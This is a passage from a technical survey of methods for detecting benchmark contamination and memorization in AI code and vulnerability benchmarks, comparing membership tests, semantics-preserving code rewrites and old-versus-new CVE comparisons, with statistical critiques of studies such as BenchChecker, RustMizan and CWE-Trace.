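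The CVEfixes finding is therefore best read as showing only that renaming variables made little difference to these models' answers. This is some evidence against recall that depends on the exact text, but it does not show whether the models had seen the CVEs or remembered their labels.

### BenchChecker: looking up the fix

BenchChecker, built by Wu and colleagues, avoids the problem of small patches by first testing whether the model trained on the project at all, then checking the project's public history to see whether the fix was already there. The first step needs only text output from the model, and the second doesn't query it, so BenchChecker also works on closed models.

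The first stage is a set of completion probes. The software looks for code that recurs within the project and withholds one word that is rare in other projects and hard for a small reference model to guess from the preceding code. It then counts how often the tested model supplies the missing word. As with the invented limit of 1187, the p-value is the probability of getting at least that many hits by guessing.

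Wu and colleagues found that an assumed guessing rate of about 0.08 worked best for Python and 0.2 for the more repetitive Java. With 50 probes of a Python project, guessing would produce about four hits, and twelve hits would give a p-value of roughly 0.0005. In practice, the software gives more weight to rarer and less guessable words. The calculation assumes that the probes are independent, which is only roughly true within one project, so the software removes near-duplicates first.

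The false alarm rate depends heavily on which words the first stage withholds. On SWE-bench Verified with StarCoder, the first stage made no false alarms, but it wrongly flagged 48.6% of the unseen projects when Wu and colleagues allowed it to withhold common words as well.

The second stage looks for the developers' fix in a snapshot of the project from the model's knowledge cutoff. The software strips comments from the fix, finds the corresponding function in the snapshot and matches the changed code line by line. If all of it has a close enough match, the software counts the task as contaminated. If the match is inconclusive, perhaps because someone has since rewritten the code, the software copies the snapshot's version into the buggy program and runs the benchmark's tests. Passing them all means the snapshot contained an equivalent fix.

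Wu and colleagues tested BenchChecker on six Python and Java benchmarks with StarCoder, StarCoder2 and CodeGen2, and checked its results against the contents of The Stack v2. This check is most reliable for StarCoder2, because the other two models came out before that dataset. BenchChecker's AUC was around 0.9, with the lowest values on the Java benchmarks, while the four baselines (loss, zlib, Min-K% and a reference model) mostly stayed near 0.5. BenchChecker's false-alarm rate was about 0.1 or less.

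Separate tests of the two stages explain the difference. These are the AUCs for StarCoder2 on SWE-bench Verified:

| Method | Was the project in the training data? | Was the fix in the training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.765 | 0.474 |
| Min-K% | 0.807 | 0.514 |
| BenchChecker | 0.999 | 0.938 |

Likelihood can help identify projects the model trained on, although some of that success may again come from distinguishing old code from new, since most of the unseen projects dated from after September 2023. Likelihood doesn't show whether the model saw the fix. BenchChecker does much better on that question because it looks up the answer in the project's history, which the baselines can't use.

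The lookup establishes probable exposure but doesn't test for memorization. It can also miss a fix that the project removed before the cutoff but that survived in an old fork. This was the case for about 3% of the Python fixes and 10% of the Java ones. About 90% of the first stage's false alarms came from new projects that reused older code.

BenchChecker flagged 326 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified as contaminated for Claude 4 Sonnet. The best agent built on that model solved 76.8% of all the tasks and 70.1% of the 174 unflagged ones. On tasks that would take a person one to four hours, excluding the flagged tasks lowered its score from 33.3% to 24.0%, and Wu and colleagues conclude that models rely more on memory when bugs are harder. But there were only 42 of these longer tasks. The agent solved eight of the 17 flagged and six of the 25 unflagged, a difference that could be due to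 chance.

The overall drop may also reflect differences in task difficulty. If fixes that survive unchanged for years tend to be simple, removing those tasks would lower the scores even of a model with no memory of them. Wu and colleagues also examined 30 tasks that the leading agents consistently failed even though the fix was probably in their training data. In 16 of them, the agents had edited the wrong part of the code.

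None of these six benchmarks is about security, but the second stage would suit CVE-based patching tests well because it uses the date of the fix rather than the date of the CVE record.

### Overlap under controlled conditions

Researchers do not have to infer exposure when they control a model's training data. *BenchGuard* (Mahmud, Rawajfih and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for vulnerability classification. The first part of the system searches the training records for near-duplicates and boilerplate and adjusts each record's weight. The second applies statistical tests to a model's answers to look for results that real reasoning would be unlikely to produce at the same accuracy.

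In experiments by Mahmud and colleagues, overlap between the training and test records raised scores, and the gain disappeared on records that did not overlap. This shows score inflation more directly than a familiarity score can, because better general skill should have raised scores on the other records too. They also deliberately added test records to the training data and separated the resulting inflation into two mechanisms. The size of the effect depends on how often a model sees each record and what else it trains on, so the size they measured wouldn't carry over to a large commercial model.

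### Hidden probabilities and later training

Most of these scores are unavailable for the models that people most want to test. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) states the usual assumption that the tester can obtain token probabilities or losses for any chosen text, but closed models often return only the text they generate. Testers can then use only completion probes, such as n-gram accuracy and BenchChecker's first stage.

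Even full access may not be enough if a model has had further training. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by training it on half the questions from each of six benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, along with worked answers from a stronger model. At that point, loss and Min-K% distinguished the trained questions from the others with an AUC of about 0.73. A method that also assumes access to the training data's distribution reached 0.89.

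The team then gave the model a short period of reinforcement learning, in which it wrote its own solutions and received rewards for correct ones. The two sets of questions became harder to tell apart, and longer training made detection worse still. The scores remained inflated:

| Stage | Average score, clean training | Average score, contaminated training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on worked answers | 38.41% | 47.23% | 8.82 points |
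| After reinforcement learning on clean questions | 40.53% | 45.55% | 5.02 points |

The inflation shrank, but more than half of it remained. Wang and colleagues attribute the concealment to a common feature of these algorithms, which reweights the model's solutions and limits how much each update can change the model. A simpler method without that feature did not hide the contamination, and adding the feature to it made detection harder again. Reinforcement learning of this broad kind is now a standard part of training models to reason and write code.

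Detection was close to chance when the team took a model that could already reason well and contaminated it as the last step of its training. The model became more confident on the questions it had trained on, but also on unseen questions from the same benchmarks, and a membership test relies on a difference between the two. Similarly, if a developer used old CVEs as practice tasks, the model might become as confident on new CVEs of the same kind as on the ones it had trained on.

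## Rewriting the code to see whether the score falls

A rewriting test needs only the model's ordinary score, unlike most membership tests. The tester changes how the code looks without changing what it does, gives the model both versions and compares the scores. If the rewrite keeps the flaw and makes it no harder to find or fix, a model that analyses the code should do equally well on both. A lower score on the rewritten version suggests that the model relied on recognizing the original text.

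Researchers call this kind of rewrite a semantics-preserving mutation. Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CodeMorph*, define it by a program's outputs. If $f_P(x)$ is what program $P$ returns for input $x$, then $P'$ preserves the semantics of $P$ when

$$f_P(x) = f_{P'}(x) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

Their definition also lets $P'$ take extra parameters, as long as these never affect the output.

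### One function, two versions

Suppose the copying function in the invented image library looks like this, with one byte per tile:

```c
int copy_tiles(char *dst, const char *src, int ntiles)
{
    if (src != NULL) {
        for (int i = 0; i < ntiles; i++)
            dst[i] = src[i];
        return 0;
    } else {
        return -1;
    }
}
```

The flaw is that nothing compares `ntiles` with the size of the buffer. A tester could rename everything, turn the `for` loop into a `while` loop, and swap the two branches by reversing the condition:

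```c
int move_blocks(char *out, const char *in, int count)
{
    if (in == NULL) {
        return -1;
    } else {
        int k = 0;
        while (k < count) {
            out[k] = in[k];
            k++;
        }
        return 0;
    }
}
```

The second version overruns its buffer on exactly the same inputs as the first. A reader who understands one should understand the other, but the two share few token sequences, so the second is much less likely to prompt a model to recall the original file.

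The missing check is also the same except for the variable's name. A model that recognized the function despite the changes could still write `count > 1187`, so the test detects memorization only when the changes stop the model from recalling the patch. PatchBench, by contrast, altered its transplanted bugs so that a memorized patch would no longer fit.

### Keeping the flaw and its label

Even simple rewrites can go wrong. If the body of the `for` loop contained a `continue` statement, the same conversion would skip `k++` and the program might never finish. The rewrite also moves the unsafe write from line 5 to line 8, so a benchmark that checks line numbers would mark a correct answer wrong unless somebody updated the label.

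*RustMizan* handles both problems automatically for code in Rust. Its software renames things using rust-analyzer, which finds every reference to a name across a project, and does other rewrites using Rust's own formatter and parsing libraries. After each step, it compiles the program and restores the previous version if compilation fails. The team tried 17 of the rewrites on each of four open-source packages, and in 61 of the 68 combinations the rewritten package compiled and passed all its existing tests. The other seven didn't compile, so the software would have rejected them.

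To keep the labels correct, the software puts a uniquely numbered comment above each vulnerable line before it reformats or inserts code, then checks where the comments ended up. When a rewrite discards comments, the software searches for the exact text of the line instead. If that text occurs more than once in a file, it leaves that file unchanged and rewrites the rest of the package. This happened in 29 of the benchmark's 173 programs. For renaming, it keeps a list of old and new names.

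### The first tests on vulnerabilities

The method reached security benchmarks in 2023 with *How Effective Are Neural Networks for Fixing Security Vulnerabilities*, by Wu, Jiang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind BenchChecker). They wanted to test Codex on public Java vulnerabilities but could not see its training data, so they took 50 vulnerabilities that developers had fixed with a change in one place and made three new versions of each: one with new names, one with a new structure and one with both. These 150 rewritten vulnerabilities make up VJBench-trans. The team restructured the code by hand, confirmed that the same tests still exposed each flaw, and searched GitHub and Google to make sure no public code matched.

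Each model learned which lines were at fault and had ten attempts at a patch. These are the numbers of vulnerabilities that some of them repaired correctly:

| Model | Original | New names | New structure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (average of 25 runs) | 10.2 | 8.1 | 10.0 | 8.7 |
| InCoder, further trained on bug fixes | 9 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| CodeGen, further trained on bug fixes | 8 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
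| InCoder | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that Codex can repair vulnerabilities it has not seen. This conclusion is too strong, because only the text was new. Codex may have seen the original fix and recognised the code despite the changes.

The larger drops are also hard to interpret. If the further-trained InCoder lost five repairs and gained none, an exact test would give a p-value of about 0.06. The rewrites didn't always keep the bugs equally hard to fix. In one case, the repair required trimming a value deep inside a long condition, and no model could fix the original. Restructuring moved that value into its own statement, and all four further-trained models then fixed the bug.

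*CFCEval* (Cheng and Yang, 2025) extended the same rewrites to Python, C++ and Ruby. Its dataset contains 106 versions of 33 vulnerabilities, including the originals. In a 20-item test graded by a language model, GitHub Copilot fixed 25% of the items both before and after rewriting, while another assistant, CodeGeeX, fixed 15% before and 20% after. Each item is worth five percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a moderate drop.

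### CodeMorph and Defects4J

Rao and colleagues tested the method on code they knew the model had seen. They took 100 files from The Stack, StarCoder's public training set, 20 for each of five languages or language groups. They removed one, three or five lines at a time, and people judged whether StarCoder's replacement did the same job as the original.

The CodeMorph software has 26 kinds of rewrite and applies them one after another. A GPT-4 model makes each change, a compiler or syntax checker tests the result, and three other models vote on whether the program still does the same thing. The software tends to choose the next change from the category that has most reduced similarity to the original. People then checked all the rewritten code by hand.

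In a trial on two files, a single rewrite had little effect, and StarCoder still completed 94.3% of tasks correctly. After the full set of rewrites, its accuracy was on average 24.67 percentage points lower than on the original code (74 fewer correct answers out of 300). The largest drop was 45 points, on tasks that involved filling in a single missing line of Python.

All the files were in StarCoder's training data, so nobody knows how far its accuracy would have fallen on unseen files, though its drop on CodeMorph's rewrites is often cited as evidence that rewriting exposes memorization. Accuracy on unseen files would probably have fallen somewhat, because CodeMorph inserts functions that nothing calls and loops that never run, and a model might complete such code less well even if it had memorized nothing. In a smaller comparison, accuracy was 15 points lower with CodeMorph's selected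 rewrites than with randomly chosen ones. Memorization would explain this gap, since the text became less familiar, but so would difficulty with unusual code.

The largest reported effect is on ordinary bugs. Defects4J-TRANS rewrites the code of real Java bugs from Defects4J, and *RustMizan* cites a result of up to 49% fewer correct patches on the rewritten versions. That figure is the worst case and is relative to the original number of correct patches, so it isn't directly comparable with CodeMorph's drop of 24.67 percentage points.

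### RustMizan

*RustMizan* (July 2026) is the most careful of these tests on security flaws, and its result differs from the others. The benchmark covers 42 publicly disclosed memory-safety vulnerabilities from 25 Rust packages (crates). The team cut most of them down by hand to smaller programs, so the same flaw may appear in a whole crate, a single file and a single function, each with the code it needs to compile. With patched versions added, the benchmark has 173 programs, 95 of them vulnerable.

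GPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Gemini 3.1 Pro each worked as an agent with a command line and a Rust compiler. They had to classify each program as vulnerable or not, name the CWE, and list the vulnerable functions and lines. They classified 56–65% of the programs correctly, not much better than the 54.9% from always answering "vulnerable". The line-level score is an F1, which combines the share of listed lines that are vulnerable with the share of vulnerable lines that the agent listed.

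The team then ran the agents on three rewritten sets, after first deleting all comments, since some mention the CVE. The neutral set has new loops, swapped branches, meaningless names such as `fn_1_abc123`, and harmless new comments and helper functions. A second set uses features particular to Rust, such as the order of certain declarations. The third set contains misleading cues, such as a comment claiming that someone has already fixed the function. These are the line-level F1 scores:

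| Model | Original | Neutral | Change (95% interval) | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.2 | 19.7 | −3.5 (−9.8 to 1.9) | 12.8 |
| GPT 5.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 | −1.1 (−4.9 to 2.1) | 14.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.1 | 20.7 | −2.4 (−9.4 to 4.1) | 19.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 20.2 | 25.2 | +5.0 (0.6 to 9.5) | 14.7 |
| Mean | 21.0 | 20.5 | −0.5 (−3.3 to 2.3) | 15.4 |

Neutral rewriting lowered the mean by half a point and the Rust-specific set lowered it by 0.7 points, each with an interval that includes zero. The team reports no clear sign of contamination, which is a fair reading of the average. A mean drop of 3.3 points, at the edge of the interval, would be about 16% of the original score, well short of the 49% reported for Defects4J. The results for single models are much less certain. Gemini's interval extends to a loss of 9.4 points, or about 40% of its score.

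The way the software makes the neutral set may explain Qwen's puzzling gain. The software deletes all the original comments, then adds new comments and helper functions around the vulnerable lines. It renames only functions and variables within ten lines of them. The new comments are therefore a good guide to where the flaw is. An agent that noticed this would score higher on the rewritten code, which could hide a drop in its score caused by the unfamiliar text.

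The F1 calculation also excluded runs that ended without a valid answer file, instead of counting them as misses. Gemini had 20 such runs on the original code and Qwen had 17, so the scores before and after rewriting may cover somewhat different programs. Each agent attempted each program only once, and the intervals don't include the variation between repeated runs.

Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, later reached a line F1 of about 40% on the 95 vulnerable programs, compared with 24–30% for the other four models. The team ran it only on the original code, so its lead could come from skill, recall or both.

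### Training models on the answers

A negative result is more convincing if the test can detect memorization known to exist. The team therefore trained three small open models on the benchmark's programs and answers for ten epochs, which raised their line F1 by 47 to 72 points. The neutral and misleading rewrites then lowered it by 44 to 77 points.

The two Qwen models show where the method works and where it fails:

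| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B, trained on answers | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, trained on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line F1, original | 9.0 | 69.1 | 6.3 | 78.7 |
| Line F1, neutral | 3.6 | 17.7 | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| Line F1, Rust-specific | 3.3 | 61.9 | 4.3 | 58.8 |
| Line F1, misleading | 2.9 | 11.3 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Yes/no accuracy, original | 50.9% | 94.7% | 52.7% | 100.0% |
| Yes/no accuracy, misleading | 44.7% | 95.9% | 46.5% | 100.0% |

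The neutral rewrites removed most of the gain on lines but much less of the gain on functions, where the trained Qwen3-4B fell from 71.6 to 67.4. On the yes/no question, even the misleading rewrites left both trained Qwen models at or near their original accuracy, but the third model, Llama-3.1-8B, fell from 80.8% to 65.6%.

The Qwen models apparently still recognised the rewritten programs and reproduced memorised verdicts. They must also have distinguished the vulnerable versions from the patched ones, because most vulnerabilities in the benchmark also have a patched program for which the right answer is "not vulnerable". Line F1 may have fallen partly because a memorised line number becomes wrong when the line moves, even if the model has identified the right bug.

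A frontier agent that has memorized which function once had a bug can open the rewritten file, find the function and read off the new line numbers. Its score might hardly change, so the test would not detect its use of memory.

The small models' training was also very different from ordinary exposure, because they were repeatedly trained on each program together with the exact answer in the required format. A commercial model is more likely to have been trained on an advisory, a patch and several copies of the crate. The control shows that neutral rewriting can reveal when a model has memorized the exact answers, and the frontier models' scores near 20% suggest that they had not. The control doesn't show that rewriting would reveal a partly memorized advisory.

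### The CVE that Gemini recalled

The team also used Docent, a tool for searching agents' transcripts, on a small sample of the runs. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro was examining smallvec, a widely used Rust crate, and in its reasoning it named CVE-2018-20991, along with the advisory number, the affected version and the lines it suspected. None of this was in the prompt, although the answer template called for the model's "thought process, recall, and explanation".

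CVE-2018-20991 is not one of the benchmark's 42 vulnerabilities, but two of the 42 do come from smallvec, so Gemini seems to have recognised the crate and remembered the wrong flaw. The transcript clearly shows recall, but that recall could have lowered the score by sending the agent to the wrong lines. Comparing average scores can't show this, because the effects of helpful and harmful recall partly cancel out.

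### Brittleness or memory

The main objection to tests that rewrite the code is that a score can fall because the model is brittle, meaning that harmless changes cause it to make errors whether or not it has seen the code before. *HEJ-Robust* (Yang, 2026) applies eight semantics-preserving rewrites to Java bugs that people wrote for testing, and presents the result as a measure of robustness. Other researchers would read the same fall in score as a sign of contamination.

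There is good evidence that models are brittle in security tasks. *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli, 2025) summarises a 2024 study by Ullah and colleagues of models including PaLM2 and GPT-4. In that study, renaming functions or variables led to wrong answers in 26% of cases, and adding library functions did so in 17%. Misleading cues also lowered the mean line F1 of the newer models that *RustMizan* tested by 5.6 points, with an interval of 2.3 to 9.9.

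The neutral set makes the same kinds of change as the misleading set, with new names, comments and blocks near the flaw, but it lowered the score by only half a point. Most of the 5.6-point fall on the misleading set must therefore come from the misleading content of the names and comments. Without the neutral set, a tester could have mistaken that fall for evidence of memorization. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell the most, from 23.2 to 12.8, which suggests that false claims of safety had a considerable effect on its answers.

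Rewriting can also remove names that legitimately help a model find the weakness. One VJBench function, `checkDirectoryTraversal`, is nearly named after its weakness, a path traversal that lets an attacker reach files outside a permitted folder. The fully rewritten version uses the vaguer name `examinePathManipulation`. The further-trained versions of InCoder and CodeGen repaired the original but not the rewrite, which may have removed a cue they had memorized or just a helpful name. *RustMizan* goes further and uses meaningless names, which would slow down a human reviewer too.

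Memorization can produce a stable score, though researchers often treat stability as a sign of understanding. Wu and colleagues, for example, call Codex robust because its score was stable. In the Rust experiments, the most stable yes/no scores belong to the Qwen models that had trained on the answers. Misleading comments lowered the accuracy of the versions without this training by about six points and had no such effect on the trained ones. A model that has memorized the verdict can repeat it without relying on the comments or analyzing the code.

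### Subtracting the drop on unseen code

A comparison group can separate the two explanations. Brittleness should lower scores on all rewritten code, while the loss of memorized cues should lower them only on code that the model has seen. The tester therefore rewrites both kinds and subtracts one drop from the other:

$$\text{effect of memory} \approx (E - E') - (U - U'),$$

where $E$ and $E'$ are the scores on exposed items before and after rewriting, and $U$ and $U'$ are the scores on unexposed items.

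Suppose an agent repairs 60 of 100 exposed vulnerabilities, but only 42 after the code is rewritten. Of 100 vulnerabilities that developers fixed after its knowledge cutoff, it repairs 45 before rewriting and 37 after. The drops are 18 and 8 points, so the estimated effect of memory is the difference, 10 points, rather than the 18 the tester would have estimated without the comparison group.

The estimate is less precise than it looks. Imagine that the 18-point drop consists of 22 repairs lost and 4 gained, and the 8-point drop of 13 lost and 5 gained. The standard error is then

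$$\sqrt{\frac{0.26-0.18^2}{100}+\frac{0.18-0.08^2}{100}} \approx 0.063,$$

which gives a 95% interval of about −2 to 22 points. With 400 items in each group, and the same proportions, the interval would be 4 to 16.

The result also depends on whether losses are compared in points or as proportions. After the rewrite, the agent lost 18% of its successes on unexposed code (8 out of 45). If brittleness causes the same proportional loss on exposed code, it explains about 11 of the 18 points lost there, and memory explains only about 7. The choice of scale matters less when the two groups of code are similarly difficult.

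Some studies have come close to this design. *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) rewrites bugs from Defects4J and the newer GitBug-Java, tests seven models on them, and examines how the drop in their scores relates to possible leakage. GitBug-Java is only a partial stand-in for unseen code because its 199 bugs date from January to October 2023, and a model with a later training cutoff may have seen their fixes.

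*DynaFix* (2025) tests a repair system on rewritten Defects4J bugs and, separately, on bugs from after the models' training cutoffs. On the two sets of newer bugs, the 95% intervals for its lead over a rival system ran from −3.6 to 25.4 points and from −8.0 to 27.4 points. With intervals that wide, a memory effect of 10 points could easily go undetected.

The experiment that trained models on the Rust answers offers a rare chance to check the subtraction, because the true effect is known. Here the same model before that training takes the place of the unexposed items. Training on the answers raised Qwen3-4B's line F1 from 9.0 to 69.1, so the inflation is 60.1 points. Neutral rewriting then cost the trained model 51.4 points and the untrained one 5.4, for an estimate of 46.0. The same calculation for each set gives:

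| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|
| True inflation in line F1 | 60.1 | 72.4 |
| Estimate from neutral rewrites | 46.0 | 69.2 |
| Estimate from Rust-specific rewrites | 1.5 | 17.9 |
| Estimate from misleading rewrites | 51.7 | 71.3 |

The score drop after the neutral rewrites accounts for about three-quarters of the inflation for one model and nearly all of it for the other. The drop after the Rust-specific rewrites accounts for very little, so the frontier models' small change on that set is almost no evidence that they weren't using memory. All these estimates of inflation are too low, because the trained models still benefited from memory after rewriting.

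The subtraction fails on the yes/no question. Training on the answers raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 43.8 points. Under misleading rewrites, the trained model gained 1.2 points while the original model lost 6.2, so the estimated effect of memory is −7.4 points.

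## Comparing old, new and private vulnerabilities

Testers can use vulnerabilities that a model can't have seen, either because they became public after its knowledge cutoff or because the code is private. They then don't need to rewrite the code to try to stop the model from using its memory. They set the same task on old public vulnerabilities and compare the scores. A higher score on the old ones suggests that the model gained from having seen them.

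This works only if the two sets are otherwise alike. If $S_{\text{old}}$ and $S_{\text{new}}$ are the two scores, then

$$S_{\text{old}} - S_{\text{new}} = I + d,$$

where $I$ is the score inflation on the old set and $d$ is how much better a model with no memory of either set would do on the old one. A gap of ten points could come entirely from $d$. If the new vulnerabilities happen to be easier, $d$ is negative, and a gap of zero could hide real inflation.

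A second model can help estimate $d$ if its training cutoff is earlier than both sets. Suppose an agent repairs 54 of 100 old vulnerabilities and 41 of 100 new ones, while a second agent, trained before either set was published, repairs 38 and 33. Memorization can't explain the second agent's five-point drop, and subtracting that from the first agent's 13-point drop leaves an estimated inflation of about eight points. This assumes that the newer vulnerabilities are harder for both agents by the same amount. With 100 vulnerabilities in each set, the margin of error on this estimate could be as large as 19 points.

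### What else changes with the date

The cutoff is uncertain. PELCRA's *LLMLagBench* tests models on time-sensitive facts and looks for the dates at which their accuracy drops. Many models turn out to have several partial cutoffs, and the date a developer gives is often wrong by months or years.

Sorting by CVE date can also misplace a vulnerability, because the fix may have become public before the CVE. The fix for CVE-2026-27979, a flaw in the web framework Next.js, became public almost four weeks earlier.

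The difficulty of the tasks can also change over time. OSS-Fuzz, the source of CyberGym's tasks, tests the same projects continuously and tends to find the shallow bugs first. A flaw it finds in old code after years of testing is probably harder to trigger than one it found in the first month. Agents might therefore do worse on CyberGym's newer tasks even if they memorized none of the older ones.

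New vulnerabilities are also scarce, because they must be disclosed after the model's training cutoff and before the test. With 100 old and 100 new tasks and success rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two rates is about 14 percentage points. Reducing it to five points would take nearly 800 tasks in each group.

### Linux kernel vulnerabilities before and after 2025

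*Calibration Without Comprehension* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2026) compares old and new vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. Its dataset, CWE-Trace, has 834 samples, made up of the vulnerable and patched code for each of 417 CVEs. Of these samples, 628 belong to CVEs from 2024 or earlier and 206 to CVEs from 2025. Two reviewers removed changes unrelated to security and kept interacting functions together, since some kernel flaws can't be seen in any single function.

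The models classified one sample at a time as vulnerable or safe, or declined to answer. They did this once without a hint and once with a hint naming the CWE to look for. The score is the average accuracy on vulnerable and patched code under both conditions, and refusals count as wrong. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

| Model | Approximate cutoff | CVEs up to 2024 | CVEs from 2025 | Change |
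|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | September 2022 | 50.2% | 53.9% | +3.7 |
| StarCoder2 7B | September 2023 | 40.8% | 41.3% | +0.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 2023 | 48.2% | 49.8% | +1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 49.7% | 51.5% | +1.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | December 2023 | 50.0% | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | June 2024 | 49.6% | 51.5% | +1.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | December 2024 | 51.3% | 50.5% | −0.8 |
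| Qwen3 4B | Early 2025 | 14.3% | 9.5% | −4.8 |
| Mean | | 44.3% | 44.7% | +0.4 |

Zibaeirad and Vieira conclude that contamination gave no measurable advantage, but the models they tested performed too poorly for a drop on newer vulnerabilities to show. The best, CodeLlama, averaged 52.1% over the two periods, and the means across models are below 50% largely because Qwen3 4B declined to answer most questions. Without a hint, DeepSeek-R1 flagged 96.1% of the older vulnerable samples but recognised only 4.5% of the patched ones as safe. GPT-4.1-mini did the opposite and called almost everything safe. A model that gives nearly the same answer regardless of the code will score about 50% on any set of vulnerable and patched pairs, old or new.

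The result shows that whatever these models remembered about kernel CVEs did not help them on this task. It is weak evidence about stronger models, which might combine skill with recall. None of the eight was a frontier model in 2026. Seven were open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and all eight had to answer from a single prompt without tools.

The old and new sets also don't match the models' training cutoffs. Five of the models had cutoffs in 2023 or earlier, so the "old" set includes CVEs from 2024 that they could not have seen, and Qwen3 4B may have seen some of the "new" ones. If memory mattered, the models with the latest cutoffs should lose most on the 2025 set. The two Qwen models did, but this is weak evidence because Qwen3-Coder lost less than a point and Qwen3 4B simply declined to answer more often.

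The newer vulnerable samples are also shorter, averaging 61 lines compared with 109 for the older ones, and fewer of them involve several functions or files (about a sixth, compared with a third). This should make them easier, but it seems to have made little difference for models that perform so close to chance.

In a separate task, the models ranked the likely CWEs for each vulnerable sample, and their score was the average of one divided by the rank of the correct answer. GPT-4.1-mini's score rose from 5.8% on the older set to 27.6% on the newer one. Zibaeirad and Vieira attribute much of the rise to the newer set having only 19 types of weakness, compared with 74 in the older set. A large difference in scores between older and newer sets can therefore have causes other than memorization.

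### Overlap with fine-tuning data

Zibaeirad and Vieira base their explanation for the null result on another experiment, in which they fine-tuned three models on each of five public vulnerability datasets. About 60% of the older kernel CVEs appear in at least one of those datasets. If the models had memorized answers during fine-tuning, they should have improved more on these CVEs than on the rest.

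After training on the LineVul dataset, Qwen3 4B's score rose by 33.2 points on the CVEs in that dataset and by 36.0 points on the others, mostly because it stopped declining to answer. A larger DeepSeek-R1 model got worse on both groups. Llama 3.1 hardly changed on the CVEs in the dataset and got worse on the others. The paper treats the Llama result as part of the null result, but memorization would predict this smaller loss on the CVEs in the training data.

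Zibaeirad and Vieira argue that two datasets can share a CVE number without sharing a function. Public datasets often attach the CVE to every function that the fixing commit touched, and label most of those functions safe. CWE-Trace keeps only the code responsible for the flaw. For all eight LineVul CVEs they checked, the vulnerable function was in the held-out part of the dataset, so the models had trained only on safe functions from those commits. In MegaVul, another dataset, the same CVE was often attached to a function in a different part of the kernel. Many samples also had the wrong CWE. They estimate that 84% of the nominally contaminated samples carried no usable signal.

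The paper's counts don't support that figure. Of the 281 overlapping samples examined, 88 had the wrong CWE and 49 came from LineVul. Eleven samples are in both groups, so these two problems affect 126 samples, or 45%. The mismatched functions in MegaVul might account for some of the difference, but the paper gives no count of them. A model could also still learn that a function is vulnerable when its CWE is wrong.

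Matching by CVE number does overstate how many functions a model has trained on, but this concerns the fine-tuning datasets. Before fine-tuning, a model may have been trained on the kernel's source code, the commit message and the advisory, and errors in LineVul or MegaVul don't affect what it learned from them. The study's only evidence about that earlier exposure is the comparison of 44.3% with 44.7%.

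### Checks on agents and explanations

*SEC-bench* includes a comparison for agents, which had to write a PoC or a patch. The team chose 15 CVEs from before the models' cutoffs and 15 from after them, and ran GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku in the same agent software. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Task and model | Solved, before cutoff | Solved, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| PoC, GPT-4o | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
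| PoC, Claude 3 Haiku | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Patch, GPT-4o | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Patch, Claude 3 Haiku | 3 of 15 | 2 of 15 |

The team found no significant difference between old and new CVEs (p = 0.27), but with 15 tasks in each group, only a very large difference would have been significant. The 95% interval for the advantage on old CVEs is about −41 to 28 points for GPT-4o's patches and −20 to 33 for Haiku's. The agents solved almost none of the PoC tasks, so those results are weak evidence either way. When the team ran another model five times on a set of 80 tasks, its success rate had a standard deviation of 7.9 points, which is larger than any difference between old and new CVEs here.

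The team sorted the CVEs by the date each identifier was reserved. People often reserve a CVE number before publishing the details, so an "old" CVE may have become public only after the cutoff. A "new" CVE may also have been fixed before the cutoff, if its identifier was reserved after the fix.

CyberGym is large enough for a much more precise comparison. If 200 of its 1,507 tasks were newer than a model's cutoff and the model solved about a fifth of all tasks, the margin of error on the difference in solve rates between older and newer tasks would be about six percentage points. Even then, a small difference would mainly be evidence about PoCs, which are less likely than patches to be in the training data.

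For *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) built software that checks a model's explanation of a vulnerability against the code and flags errors, such as a claim that a function frees memory when it doesn't. They applied it to six models, including Claude Sonnet 5, on 851 pairs of vulnerable and fixed C and C++ functions. Most of the pairs came from two public datasets, but 269 were newly collected. The models made reasoning errors about as often on CVEs gathered after the models' training dates as on the others, though the paper gives no figures for this comparison.

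Reasoning errors are a poor way to detect score inflation, because in the same study they were almost equally common in correct and incorrect verdicts. A model that had memorized that a function was vulnerable could therefore give a made-up reason and still get credit for the verdict, with little change in its rate of reasoning errors.

Hu and colleagues also found more direct signs of recall. In an earlier part of the study, two security experts read four models' free-form explanations for 64 pairs of use-after-free bugs. Claude Sonnet 5 cited outside knowledge, such as a known CVE or fix, in 44% of cases, and the experts judged 61% of those claims wrong. The other three models cited outside knowledge in at most 2% of cases.

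In one example, Sonnet 5 called both the flawed and the fixed version of the kernel function `kvm_ioctl_create_device` vulnerable and cited CVE-2019-6974. Hu and colleagues count the citation as a mistake because they classify this CVE as a reference-counting error, not a use-after-free. But according to the CVE's public description, the reference-counting error is in this function and leads to a use-after-free. Sonnet 5 seems to have recalled the right CVE but missed the fix in the second version.

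That kind of recall doesn't improve a model's overall score on a test made of pairs, because the correct answers it adds on vulnerable versions are offset by errors on patched ones. It would raise the score on a benchmark with far more vulnerable functions than patched ones. CWE-Trace's balanced pairs may be one reason exposure had no visible effect there.

### Public and private code

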